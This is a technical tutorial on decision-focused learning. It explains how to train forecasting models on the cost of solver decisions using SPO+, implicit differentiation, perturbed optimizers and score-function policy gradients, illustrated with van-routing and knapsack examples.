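# Policy-gradient training against non-differentiable downstream costs, and when to prefer it to a learned cost surrogate

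## Training a model on the cost of the decisions it leads to

Many machine-learning models supply numbers that another program uses to make decisions. A route planner uses forecasts of travel times, for example, and a production scheduler uses forecasts of demand. Decision-focused learning trains the model on how the resulting route or schedule turns out, rather than on how accurate its forecasts are. This is difficult because models are usually trained with derivatives, and the step from forecast to decision often has no useful derivative. Policy-gradient training avoids this problem by making the model's output random, measuring how each sampled output turns out, and shifting the model towards the outputs that did well. Another approach fits a second, differentiable model to the measured outcomes and trains the forecasting model through it. Choosing between the two is harder when the relation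 between decisions and their costs shifts over time.

Vehicle routing is the example with which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduce the problem. A model takes in the current traffic, the weather, the date and the hour, and predicts the travel time on every stretch of road. A route planner (an optimisation program, or solver) treats those predictions as if they were true and returns the quickest route it can find. A van drives the route, and the clock gives the minutes it really took. The chain has four links:

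input → model output → decision → downstream cost

The downstream cost is the number used to score the decision, here the minutes driven. Lower is better, so we negate a profit to make it a cost. A cost evaluation is one measurement of this cost. If the day's true travel times were recorded, it requires running the solver and adding up the travel times for its decision, but without that record it may require sending out a van to measure the driving time.

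The predictions affect driving time only through the choice of route. Two sets of predictions that produce the same route therefore result in the same driving time, even if one is far more accurate than the other.

### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term prediction-focused learning for the standard practice of training a model to predict accurately, usually by minimising the mean squared error, and then passing its predictions to a solver. Decision-focused learning can use the same model and solver, but trains the model on the quality of the resulting decisions.

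Standard practice is justified when predictions are perfect, because the solver then gets the true problem and returns the best decision. But no model is perfect, and Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, point out that training always trades errors in one place against errors in another. Training on squared error makes that trade without regard to which errors change the decision.

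The knapsack problem shows why this matters. A model predicts the unknown values of a set of items, and a solver uses the predictions to choose the most valuable set that fits in a bag. If the model overestimates an item that belongs in the bag, the solver still packs it and the error does no harm. If the model underestimates the item by the same amount, the solver may leave it out. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (Silvestri, Berden and colleagues, 2026) uses this illustration, and Mandi and colleagues work through a version with numbers. Their bag has room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3, so the solver should choose the second. The table lists a plain overestimate of the second item, followed by their four predictions.

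| Predicted values (first item, second item) | Squared error | Item packed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 4 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 2.5, 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 1.5, 3 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 1.5, 4 | 2 | second | 0 |
| 0.5, 3 | 4 | second | 0 |

The prediction in the bottom row has the largest squared error of the five, but it still leads to the right choice. The only prediction that leads to a loss of value has an error of 1.

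The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes the same point with fitted models. A driver chooses between two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost varies with a feature x, such as the weather. The driver only needs the model to identify the value of x at which the better route changes, which is near x = 1 in Liu's data. Of two candidate lines, the ordinary least-squares line fits the data much better, but it puts the switch at x = 4, so it picks the wrong route everywhere in between. The other line fits visibly worse but puts the switch in the right place.

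Experiments partly support the point these toy cases were built to make. Wilder and colleagues found, across several domains, that decision-focused training often produced better decisions from less accurate predictions. In shortest-path experiments by Elmachtoub and Grigas, a linear model trained with a decision-focused loss beat a random forest, a much more flexible model, even where the true relation was highly nonlinear. The benefit of their method generally grew as the model became a poorer match for the true relation.

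Liu explains that decision-focused training helps most when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Such a model will always make some errors, and it is better for them to fall where they don't affect any decision. When the model can represent the true process, training for accuracy tends to need less data, because a record of travel times gives a number for every road, while the cost of the chosen route is a single number. A team with a well-matched forecasting model and little data may therefore do better to stay with squared error.

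### Regret, and the cost of repairs

Raw cost is a poor guide to how well a model is doing, because some days are slow whatever route the van takes. Regret corrects for this. It is the cost of the decision taken minus the cost of the best decision possible in hindsight:

regret = f(z(ŷ), y) − f(z(y), y)

Here y denotes the true quantities, ŷ the predicted ones, z(·) the decision the solver returns for either, and f the downstream cost. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's routing example, regret is the extra travel time from planning on predicted rather than true times. If the chosen route took 34 minutes and the best one would have taken 30, the regret is 4 minutes. They call regret the SPO loss, after the initials of their paper's title.

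The second term of the regret, the hindsight term, does not depend on the model, so Mandi and colleagues conclude that minimising regret is equivalent to minimising the cost itself. This is useful when the hindsight term cannot be computed. For example, driving a van along one route gives no travel times for the others. The equivalence requires true costs that do not depend on the decision. Liu mentions costs that an adversary chooses in response to the decision as a case where it fails.

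Regret also assumes that the decision is feasible. That assumption can fail when the unknown quantities determine which options are available, rather than only how good each option is. *Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (Hu, Lee and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a merchant who orders stock before knowing how much warehouse space there will be. If the forecast of space was too high, the merchant has to pay a disposal company to take the excess goods and write off what they cost. A manufacturer who has made too little has to buy the shortfall from a more expensive supplier.

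Hu and colleagues handle this with two additions. A correction function turns the infeasible decision into a feasible one after the truth is known, and a penalty charges for the change:

post-hoc regret = f(z_corr, y) − f(z(y), y) + penalty

where z_corr is the repaired decision. Suppose the merchant orders 100 units, each worth 10, and finds room for 80. Throwing away a unit costs 2. After the repair the merchant sells 80 units, which is all that anyone could have sold, so the first two terms cancel. The 20 discarded units cost 40, and that is the post-hoc regret. When the decision needs no repair, post-hoc regret and regret are the same number.

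### Gradients, backpropagation and policies

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

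Backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, works backwards from the loss through each step of the calculation, multiplying together how strongly each step responds to the one before it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, describes this backward pass as a way of carrying out the chain rule. For the van, the product has three factors: the response of the minutes to the route, of the route to the predicted times, and of the predicted times to the parameters. A tiny change in a predicted time almost always leaves the route unchanged, so the second factor is almost always zero, which makes the whole product zero.

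Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, can avoid that factor. It trains a policy, which Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) define in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* as a distribution over actions. Treating a model as a policy means reading its output as a probability distribution and drawing one value from it. For example, a travel-time model that would ordinarily predict 20 minutes for a road instead gives a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of, say, 2, and the planner uses a random draw from the curve, such as 18.7 or 22.1. The standard deviation is called the smoothing width because the average cost over all draws changes gradually as the centre of the curve moves, even though the cost of a single draw can jump. Silvestri and colleagues add this kind of noise during training and remove it when the model is used.

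The idea is useful here because computing the gradient of the average cost requires the derivative of the probabilities, not of the cost. Mohamed and colleagues note that the cost may be a black box that returns only a number. Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences in which each action changes the situation for the next. A forecast that leads to one route and one cost is a much simpler case, and the one Williams gave the most attention.

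### Three remedies and a shared name

A structure-specific loss is a differentiable training loss derived by hand from the known form of the decision problem. The best-known example is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas derived for problems with a linear objective. It replaces regret with a convex (bowl-shaped) function that gradient descent can minimize.

A score-function policy gradient treats the model as a policy and trains it on the real cost directly. It samples outputs, evaluates the cost of each, and makes the lower-cost ones more probable.

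A learned cost surrogate is a differentiable model fit to measured costs. During training, it replaces the real cost, and the gradient backpropagates through it to the forecasting model.

The literature uses "surrogate" for both SPO+ and learned models of the cost. Silvestri and colleagues discuss both as surrogate losses. In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe their method as a move from "hand-crafting surrogate losses" to learning them automatically, so the term covers both the losses they replace and the ones they propose. Elmachtoub and Grigas could prove, under stated conditions, that minimising SPO+ also minimises regret, because they knew the form of the problem. A learned surrogate does not need that knowledge, but it guides training only as well as it fits the real loss, and Silvestri and colleagues warn that the two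 losses may have their minimums at different points.

### Where the methods come from

Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace the score-function estimator to work by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva in 1968 and by Rubinstein in 1969. Later researchers extended it to processes that unfold over time, and Williams independently reached the same extension in 1992 for neural networks with random units. The estimator is also called the likelihood-ratio estimator or REINFORCE, the name Williams gave his algorithms.

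Williams's guarantee that REINFORCE moves in the right direction on average assumes a stationary environment, where the inputs and the rewards for given outputs follow fixed distributions. Williams also cites work from 1990 by Schmidhuber and Huber, who trained controllers by backpropagating through a model that was still learning. Learned surrogates are therefore about as old as REINFORCE.

Training on decisions came later. Kao and colleagues did it in 2009 for unconstrained quadratic problems, and Donti, Amos and Kolter did it in 2017 for constrained convex ones. Elmachtoub and Grigas also posted their paper in 2017, and *Management Science* published it in 2022. Wilder and colleagues extended the approach to combinatorial problems, where the options are discrete, and called it decision-focused learning. Other groups have called much the same thing task-based learning, end-to-end learning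 or predict+optimize, which makes the literature harder to search.

For most of this period the two lines of work developed mostly separately, and the leading decision-focused methods depended on the structure of the problem. They usually required a linear objective, with the unknown quantities appearing only in that objective. Silvestri and colleagues joined the two lines of work by applying Williams's estimator to post-hoc regret. Their method requires a bounded cost but assumes nothing about the form of the optimisation problem.

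## Find out why the cost gives no gradient, and whether its structure supplies one

In symbols, with parameters ω, prediction ŷ and decision z(ŷ), the chain rule for the cost is

d(cost)/dω = d(cost)/dz × dz/dŷ × dŷ/dω

The first and last factors are usually easy to compute. The middle one, the solver's response to its inputs, is the one that fails.

Suppose a van has two possible routes that really take 30 and 34 minutes, and the model predicts 36 and 33. The planner picks the second route, so the cost is 34 minutes of driving. If the first prediction moves to 35.9 or 36.1, the planner still picks the second route, so the derivative of the cost is zero. The cost changes only when the first prediction falls below 33. The planner then switches routes and the cost drops from 34 to 30 at a single point, where no derivative exists.

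Silvestri and colleagues write out the same product for post-hoc regret and find that every term contains dz/dŷ. Adding a penalty for infeasible decisions doesn't help, because the repair and its penalty also depend on the prediction only through the decision.

Steps can also arise when decisions need not be whole numbers, as in a linear program, where the objective and constraints are all linear. Mandi and colleagues point out that such a program always has an optimum at a corner of the feasible region, the set of allowed decisions. There are finitely many corners, so as the predicted costs change, the answer stays at one corner and then jumps to another. Predictions that set the constraints, however, can move the corners themselves.

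### Three causes, and a test for each

A stepwise solver breaks the chain of gradients in the middle, between the model's output and the cost. The chain can also break earlier, if the model's output is discrete, or later, if the cost is a black box. The remedies differ, so it is worth testing for each.

You can test the solver by raising one predicted number in a single training example by 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%, and solving again each time. A combinatorial solver returns the same decision until the change is large enough to produce a different one. A solver for a smooth problem, such as dividing a budget among investments with a penalty on risk, returns a slightly different decision each time. The size of the change that flips the decision shows roughly how far any smoothing will have to reach.

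Discrete outputs are words, categories or whole numbers. A language model's internal scores vary smoothly, but the word it samples either stays the same or changes to a different one. Whether the structure can supply a gradient depends on whether the next program could accept something halfway between two outputs. Mandi and colleagues note that picking the largest of several scores is a linear program, and that adding an entropy term to it gives the softmax function, which returns proportions such as 70% of one option and 30% of another. A neural network can often take such a blend as input, but a compiler can't accept a blend of two commands.

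A black-box cost may still have a derivative that the software does not expose. One way to check is to change one input by smaller and smaller amounts and divide each change in cost by the change in input. If the ratio settles on a nonzero number, the cost is smooth there and has a slope that the software does not report. If the ratio is zero almost everywhere and enormous at a few points, the cost changes in jumps. In a simulator with random elements, both runs need the same random seed, or noise will obscure the difference. A live system has no seed to fix, so the test may take many repeated measurements.

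When the cost is smooth and has few inputs, these ratios can serve as the gradient. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used them to recover a garment's density and two stiffness values from video, because its cloth simulator provided no derivatives. The method needs at least one extra run per input, which rules it out for a planner with ten thousand predicted road times.

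One application can have all three problems. When a model writes a program and a test suite counts the failures, the output is discrete, the test suite is a black box, and the count changes in steps.

### Differentiating a convex problem

If the decision problem is smooth and convex, we can compute the derivative of the solver's output with respect to its input. Suppose a planner chooses the quantity z that minimises ½qz² − ŷz, where q is a positive constant. At the minimum the slope in z is zero, so qz − ŷ = 0. When ŷ changes slightly, z must change to keep this equation true, which gives dz/dŷ = 1/q. This method, called implicit differentiation, works even when the equation can't be solved for z by hand.

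With constraints, one differentiates the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. At the optimum, the gradient of the objective and the weighted gradients of the constraints sum to zero, and any constraint with slack has zero weight. Differentiating these conditions gives linear equations whose solution contains dz/dŷ. Mandi and colleagues trace the approach to OptNet, Amos and Kolter's 2017 system for convex quadratic programs. The later cvxpylayers library covers a much larger class of convex problems. Both allow predictions in the constraints as well as the objective.

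The method needs a curved objective. In the example, 1/q is undefined when q is zero, and a linear program has the same problem. Wilder and colleagues fix this by dropping any whole-number requirement and subtracting γ‖z‖², a small multiple of the decision's squared length, from the value to be maximised. They use the modified problem only for training.

In the two-item knapsack from the previous section, with predicted values v₁ = 2.5 and v₂ = 3, the modified problem packs the fraction ½ + (v₁ − v₂)/(4γ) of the first item, clipped to [0, 1]. With γ = 0.5 the fraction is 0.25, and raising v₁ by 0.1 raises it by 0.05. With γ = 0.1 the formula gives −0.75, so the fraction is 0 and the gradient is zero again. So γ has to be large enough for the decision to respond to the predicted values, but small enough for the modified problem to resemble the original.

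Implicit differentiation also assumes that the solver has reached the optimum. Using a simulated chain of weights and springs, Shu and colleagues stopped the solver early, after one to ten passes, as real-time software does, and compared the implicit derivative with the exact derivative of the steps the solver had run. For the stiffest springs, the two derivatives were nearly at right angles.

They then used both gradients to fit spring stiffness. When the target data came from a fully converged solver, the exact derivative gave the better fit in all 40 trials at up to four passes. When the target came from the same truncated solver, the fits did not clearly differ from two passes onward. A team that cuts its solver short should therefore check the gradient against small changes to the solver as it actually runs.

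### Losses for linear objectives

SPO+ needs no change to the solver. For a cost that is linear in the predicted numbers, the loss is

SPO+ = 2ŷ·z(y) − y·z(y) + max over z of (y·z − 2ŷ·z)

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For the van with routes of 30 and 34 minutes, this simplifies to max(0, 4 + 2d), where d is the predicted time of the first route minus that of the second. With predictions of 36 and 33, d is 3 and the loss is 10, while the regret is 4. The loss is never below the regret, and it slopes towards the right answer however wrong the prediction is. It reaches zero at d = −2, where the model predicts that the better route is faster by half the true gap. Training therefore builds in a safety margin.

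The gradient is 2(z(y) − z(2ŷ − y)), and computing it takes one new solver call. Here 2ŷ − y = (42, 32), so the solver picks the second route, and the gradient is +2 for the first predicted time and −2 for the second. A descent step lowers the first prediction and raises the second.

SPO+ requires the true cost of every option, so a log of only the roads the van drove is not enough. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) notes that the known guarantees for SPO+ assume that the true costs scatter symmetrically around their mean and that the model can represent the true relation, conditions under which squared error tends to do better anyway.

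Perturbed optimizers, which Berthet and colleagues introduced in 2020, smooth the solver by adding random noise to the predicted costs, solving many times and averaging the decisions. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3 on each predicted time, the planner picks the second route about 76% of the time, and that share changes gradually with the prediction, which gives a useful derivative. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the planner picks the second route practically every time, and the gradient is almost zero again. The derivative of the average is computed from the sampled decisions and their noise, without access to the solver's internals. However, the cost must still be differentiable in the averaged decision. A companion loss avoids this requirement if the best decision for each training example is on record.

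Gupta and Huang start from the predicted cost of the best-looking decision, V(ŷ), which is 33 minutes for the van. V has no jumps, because two routes have equal predicted times at the moment they swap places. Now add 1% of the true times, 0.30 and 0.34, to the predictions. V rises by 0.34, and dividing by 0.01 gives 34, the real time on the chosen route. The real cost is therefore a slope of V, and the difference between two values of V approximates it:

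cost ≈ (V(ŷ + hy) − V(ŷ − hy)) / 2h

The gradient of this loss is (z(ŷ + hy) − z(ŷ − hy))/2h, which takes two solver calls. With h = 1, the solver picks the first route for (66, 67) and the second for (6, −1), so the gradient is (½, −½), which points the same way as SPO+. With h = 0.5, it picks the second route both times and the gradient is zero. In this example, the loss is a ramp that extends 4h to either side of the switching point and is flat outside that range.

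Gupta and Huang call this a perturbation gradient (PG) loss, which is unrelated to the policy gradient. With more data and a suitably shrinking h, the model that minimises their one-sided version of the loss approaches the best model in its class, even when no model in the class matches the true relation. The proof assumes that the predictions spread smoothly rather than piling up on a few values. In a simulated problem with a mismatched model, the excess regret shrank towards zero with more data for their loss but not for SPO+. However, their loss is non-convex, so its minimum may be hard to find.

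| Method | Decision problem | What training needs | Solver calls per example and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | Strictly convex objective, convex constraints, fractional decisions | A cost differentiable in the decision | 1, plus a linear system |
| Relaxation with a quadratic term | Linear objective and constraints; whole numbers only after relaxing | The same | 1, plus a linear system |
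| SPO+ | Objective linear in the predictions, known feasible region | True costs of all options | 1, after finding the best decision once |
| Perturbed optimizers | Objective linear in the predictions, known feasible region | A cost differentiable in the decision, or recorded best decisions | One per noise sample |
| Directional gradients | Objective linear in the predictions, known feasible region | True costs of all options | 2 |

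The requirement of a linear objective recurs for statistical as well as computational reasons. Liu explains that with a linear objective only the average of each unknown cost matters, so a good estimate of each road's average cost is enough. With a nonlinear objective, the best decision may depend on the full distribution of possible costs.

The choice of methods also narrows when predictions appear in the constraints. Silvestri and colleagues list several methods for that case, each with limits. One covers only linear packing and covering problems, another requires a linear prediction model, and a third relaxes the whole-number requirement.

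### When the relaxed problem has the wrong optimum

Dropping a whole-number requirement can change which predictions look good. Silvestri and colleagues prove this with a small example, which has two adjustable constants. With those constants set to 10 and 1, the problem is to minimise y₀z₀ + y₁z₁ subject to

- 18z₀ + z₁ ≥ 9
- z₁ − 2z₀ ≥ −1
- 0 ≤ z₀ ≤ 1 and z₁ ≤ 10
- z₀ a whole number

We can read z₀ as whether to rent a machine and z₁ as the hours of labour needed. The true cost is 0 for the rental and 1 for each hour of labour. Renting leaves one hour of work and not renting leaves nine, so the best decision is (1, 1), at a cost of 1. Without the whole-number rule, the best decision is to rent half a machine and do no work, (½, 0), at a cost of 0.

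Now let a model predict the rental price, with the price of labour correctly predicted as 1:

| Predicted rental | Relaxed decision | Relaxed regret | Whole-number decision | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (½, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 5 | (½, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 12 | (½, 0) | 0 | (0, 9) | 8 |
| 20 | (0, 9) | 9 | (0, 9) | 8 |

At a predicted rental of 20, the relaxed regret is 9, so training lowers the prediction. Once the prediction falls below 18, the relaxed regret is zero and training stops lowering it, but the real decision stays wrong until the prediction falls below 8. Any prediction between 8 and 18 therefore has zero relaxed regret but a real loss of 8. Larger constants can make the real loss arbitrarily large.

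The example is extreme. In shortest-path and matching problems, the corners of the relaxed region already have whole-number coordinates, so relaxing does not change the optimum. In Mandi and colleagues' experiments on integer programs, training SPO+ with the relaxed solver gave about the same regret as training with the exact one and took much less time. They warn that this result may depend on how far apart the relaxed and whole-number optima are.

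A team can check this on its own data by solving both the exact and relaxed problems with the recorded true values. If the decisions mostly agree, relaxation is a reasonable shortcut. If the relaxed solver often rents half a machine, a loss that calls the exact solver, such as SPO+ or the directional-gradient loss, is safer.

### Simulators that supply derivatives

When the cost comes from a physical simulation, a differentiable simulator can return derivatives along with the result. Shu and colleagues write that fitting and design problems often take much less computation to solve with these derivatives, especially when there are many inputs. The derivatives are less reliable where objects collide, stick or slip.

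Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate the problem with a step function. The outcome is 0 if θ + w is negative and 1 otherwise, where θ is the input and w is random noise with standard deviation σ. The average outcome rises smoothly with θ, with a slope of about 0.4/σ at θ = 0. But the derivative is zero in every run, so averaging the derivatives over any number of runs still gives zero. Because the derivatives are all identical, their variance doesn't reveal the error.

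Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, which makes the gradient estimate correct on average but wrong in most batches. Suppose σ is 1 and the ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001. The slope on the ramp is 1,000, and near θ = 0 about one run in 2,500 lands there. The correct gradient is 0.4, but a batch of 100 runs gives an estimate of 0 about 96% of the time and 10 or more otherwise. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They give friction as an example, where a narrower ramp is more realistic but makes the problem worse. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for collisions, where stiffer contact is more realistic but makes the gradients much noisier.

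Following a correct derivative can also lead to a bad result. In another of Suh and colleagues' examples, a ball strikes a pivoting bar and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the gradient improves the hit until the ball misses the bar. Optimizing the average over noisy throws avoids this, because some throws miss and lower the average before the aim gets too close to the edge.

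A cost that depends only on contact gives no gradient before contact happens. Shu and colleagues launched their chain at a wall at sixty speeds, and the derivative of the contact energy was exactly zero at the five speeds where the chain never reached the wall. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) lists this as one of two main reasons robotics researchers avoid simulator gradients, along with errors at the moment of contact. It proposes computing gradients between objects that have not yet touched. Shu and colleagues caution that directions from a modified contact model may not be the gradient of the simulated cost, so the usual convergence guarantees don't carry over.

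How much the jumps matter in practice is still in dispute. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced empirical bias and devised a test for it. If a function is smooth, large differences in its values should come with noticeable gradients. The test therefore trusts the simulator's gradients only if

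Var(gradient) + allowance ≥ 2(1 − c) × Var(cost)/σ² − 2 × |mean gradient|²

where the allowance covers sampling error and c, which they set to 0.3, permits some departure from a perfectly quadratic function. For the step function at θ = 0 with σ = 1, the variance of the cost is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.35. The gradients are all zero, so the left-hand side is close to zero and the test fails. Their method then falls back on the score-function estimate. For a straight line the right-hand side is negative and the test passes.

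On standard robotics control tasks, however, Onoda and colleagues got strong results without any such test. They weighted the simulator and score-function gradients at each time step according to how noisy each was, and empirical bias appeared to matter little. Noise may therefore be a bigger problem than bias for long simulated movements. But a cost that depends on one abrupt change, as the van's does when the planner switches routes, is much closer to the step function.

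## Choose what to sample and derive the policy gradient

Every method in the previous section depends on some structure in the problem, such as a curved objective, true costs for all the options, or a simulator with usable derivatives. The score-function policy gradient instead needs a model that produces random outputs and one measured cost for each output.

### Smoothing a choice between two routes

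Suppose a van can take route A, which takes 30 minutes, or route B, which takes 20. The planner has the true time for B but only the model's prediction for A, and it picks A whenever that prediction is under 20. The model predicts 18, so the van takes A and drives for 30 minutes. As in the earlier van example, the derivative of the cost with respect to the prediction is zero here, because the cost changes only where the prediction crosses 20.

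Now treat the model's output as the mean μ of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 2, and give the planner a random draw from it. A draw falls below 20 about 84% of the time, so the average cost is

J(μ) = 20 + 10 × Φ((20 − μ)/σ) = 20 + 10 × 0.8413 = 28.41 minutes

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The slope of this curve at μ = 18 is −10 × 0.2420/2 = −1.21, where 0.2420 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1. Each extra minute of predicted time lowers the average drive by about 1.2 minutes, so gradient descent raises the prediction.

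The smoothing width determines how useful this slope is:

| σ | Average cost at μ = 18 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.00 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 28.41 | −1.21 |
| 8 | 25.99 | −0.48 |

As with perturbed optimizers, too small a width leaves the curve almost flat. With a width of 8, the choice of route is almost random, and the average cost is a poor guide to what the prediction of 18 would lead to.

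This calculation used the true times of both routes. In a real problem nobody has a formula for J, so we have to estimate the gradient from sampled costs.

### The derivation

Let θ stand for the parameters of the distribution (here μ and σ), p_θ(ŷ) for its density, and C(ŷ) for the downstream cost of the decision that the solver makes from the draw ŷ. Mohamed and colleagues and Silvestri and colleagues both go through the same steps:

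1. J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(ŷ) C(ŷ) dŷ
2. ∇J(θ) = ∫ C(ŷ) ∇p_θ(ŷ) dŷ
3. ∇J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(ŷ) C(ŷ) ∇log p_θ(ŷ) dŷ
4. ∇J(θ) = E[C(ŷ) ∇log p_θ(ŷ)]
5. ∇J(θ) ≈ (1/S) × the sum over S draws of C(ŷᵢ) ∇log p_θ(ŷᵢ)

Line 1 is the smoothed cost, the average of C over all draws. Line 2 moves the gradient inside the integral. C stays outside the gradient because θ affects only how often a given draw occurs, not its cost, so the derivative of the solver does not appear.

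Line 2 is correct but hard to estimate, because ∇p_θ is negative in places and so is not a distribution we can sample from. Line 3 uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p/p, to replace ∇p with p ∇log p wherever p is positive. The integral is then an average over draws from p (line 4), which line 5 estimates from a finite sample (a Monte Carlo estimate).

The estimator is named after the score, ∇log p_θ(ŷ). The score averages to zero over all draws. If C is 1 everywhere, then J is 1 for every θ, so its gradient is zero and line 4 gives E[∇log p_θ(ŷ)] = 0. Subtracting a constant from every cost therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. The hindsight term in the regret is constant for each training example, so raw cost and regret have the same average gradient.

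Because the score averages to zero, the gradient equals the covariance between the cost and the score, as Mohamed and colleagues point out. If draws above the mean tend to have lower costs than draws below it, the covariance is negative and gradient descent raises the mean.

### Two sampled updates

For a normal distribution,

log p = −(ŷ − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ − ½ log 2π

and its two derivatives are

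∂log p/∂μ = (ŷ − μ)/σ²

∂log p/∂σ = (ŷ − μ)²/σ³ − 1/σ

Backpropagation then carries the first derivative from μ to the model's parameters. When there are several predictions with independent noise on each, their log-densities add, and each prediction's score is multiplied by the same cost.

In the example, σ² is 4. Suppose the first draw is 17, so the planner picks A and the regret is 10 minutes. The score is (17 − 18)/4 = −0.25 and the gradient estimate is 10 × (−0.25) = −2.5, so a descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the mean from 18 to 18.25. If the draw had been 19, the planner would also have picked A, but the score would be +0.25 and the mean would fall to 17.75. The table adds a draw for which the planner picks the faster route, and shows the estimates from raw cost beside those from regret.

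| Draw | Route | Regret | Score | Estimate from regret | Mean after the step | Estimate from raw cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 10 | −0.25 | −2.5 | 18.25 | −7.5 |
| 19 | A | 10 | +0.25 | +2.5 | 17.75 | +7.5 |
| 21 | B | 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 18 | +15 |

A bad outcome moves the mean away from the draw that led to it. Draws below 18 raise the mean, draws between 18 and 20 lower it, and draws above 20 leave it unchanged. Draws below 18 are more frequent than those between 18 and 20 (50% against 34%) and lie further from the mean on average. The mean therefore tends to rise, and the average estimate is exactly −1.21. Using raw cost gives the same average, but then the draw of 21, the only one that led to the better route, pushes the mean furthest in the wrong direction. The next section covers how to reduce this noise.

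As the mean passes 20, the gradient weakens. At a mean of 24, the average cost is 20.23 minutes and the slope is only −0.27. The gradient does not target the true value of 30, because any prediction above 20 gives the right route. Silvestri and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy. On a 50-item knapsack problem, predictions trained with the policy gradient had about seven times the squared error of those from a model trained for accuracy, but less than half the regret.

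The width σ can be trained too. At a mean of 18, the derivative of the average cost with respect to σ is −1.21, so descent widens the distribution, which makes draws above 20 more common. At a mean of 22, the derivative is +1.21, so descent narrows the distribution. When Silvestri and colleagues trained σ this way, it generally shrank, though for some outputs it first grew slightly for about ten passes through the data.

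### The training loop

1. Take a batch of inputs and run the model to get a mean μ for each predicted quantity.
2. Draw ŷ from the normal distribution with mean μ and width σ. Treat the drawn number as a constant from here on.
3. Run the solver on ŷ and measure the cost of its decision, or the regret if the best possible cost is available.
4. Multiply each cost by log p_θ(ŷ) and average over the batch.
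5. Backpropagate through log p_θ(ŷ) only, and take a descent step.
6. After each pass through the data, run the solver on μ itself for a separate validation set. Stop when the validation cost stops improving.

The product in step 4 makes standard software compute the right gradient. Its value doesn't measure model quality and may rise while the model improves, so the validation cost in step 6 is the measure of progress.

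A common bug occurs in step 2. Many libraries can draw ŷ as μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal variable, and track its dependence on μ. If that dependence is still tracked when log p is differentiated, ŷ − μ equals σε, so μ cancels out of log p and the gradient for μ is always zero.

Silvestri and colleagues ran this loop with batches of 32 and one draw per example. They used one trainable width for each predicted quantity because widths that varied with the input gave no significant improvement.

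### When the estimator is wrong on average

Line 2 of the derivation exchanges a gradient and an integral, which is not always allowed. Mohamed and colleagues give three conditions:

- The density is continuously differentiable in its parameters.
- The product of the cost and the density has a finite integral and is differentiable in the parameters.
- Some function of ŷ with a finite integral is at least as large as the size of C(ŷ)∇p_θ(ŷ), whatever the parameters.

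None of the three conditions requires the cost to be continuous, so the solver can jump between decisions. Silvestri and colleagues argue that all three hold for a normal distribution with a positive width and a bounded cost. One can add a small constant to σ to keep it above zero, and assign a large but finite cost to a solver crash or an infeasible plan. A bounded cost is sufficient but not necessary, and a quadratic cost also works.

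Their argument for the third condition has a gap because it bounds the gradient of the density over every possible mean. For any ŷ, some mean lies exactly one standard deviation away, where the gradient is largest, so the bound is the same at every ŷ and its integral over the real line is infinite. *Diffusion-DFL* (Zhao, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) states the condition only for parameters close to the current ones. The bound then falls quickly in the tails and its integral is finite, so the conclusion still holds.

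Exchanging the derivative and the integral fails when a parameter moves the edge of the range of possible outputs. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution between 0 and θ with a cost equal to the draw. The average cost is θ/2, so the true gradient is +½. The density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ for every draw and the estimator averages −½, which has the wrong sign.

Adding uniform noise to a prediction causes the same problem. In the two-route problem, suppose we draw uniformly between μ − 4 and μ + 4. At μ = 18 the planner picks A three-quarters of the time, and the true slope is −1.25. But the density is ⅛ everywhere inside the range, so its derivative with respect to μ is zero there and every gradient estimate is zero. Normal noise avoids this because its density has no edges.

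Travel times cannot be negative, so a team may want to clip negative draws to zero. This is safe if the team treats clipping as part of the cost function and computes log p on the unclipped draw.

### Where to put the randomness

The derivation holds for any ŷ the model samples, not just a travel time, as long as software can compute the gradient of ŷ's log-probability. C includes every step after sampling, and none of those steps has to be differentiable.

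| What is random | Log-probability | What C contains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantities | Normal density, one term per quantity | Solver and outcome |
| The decision | Log of the chosen option's probability | Outcome only |
| Words of a text | Sum over the words | Compiler, tests or a reader's score |
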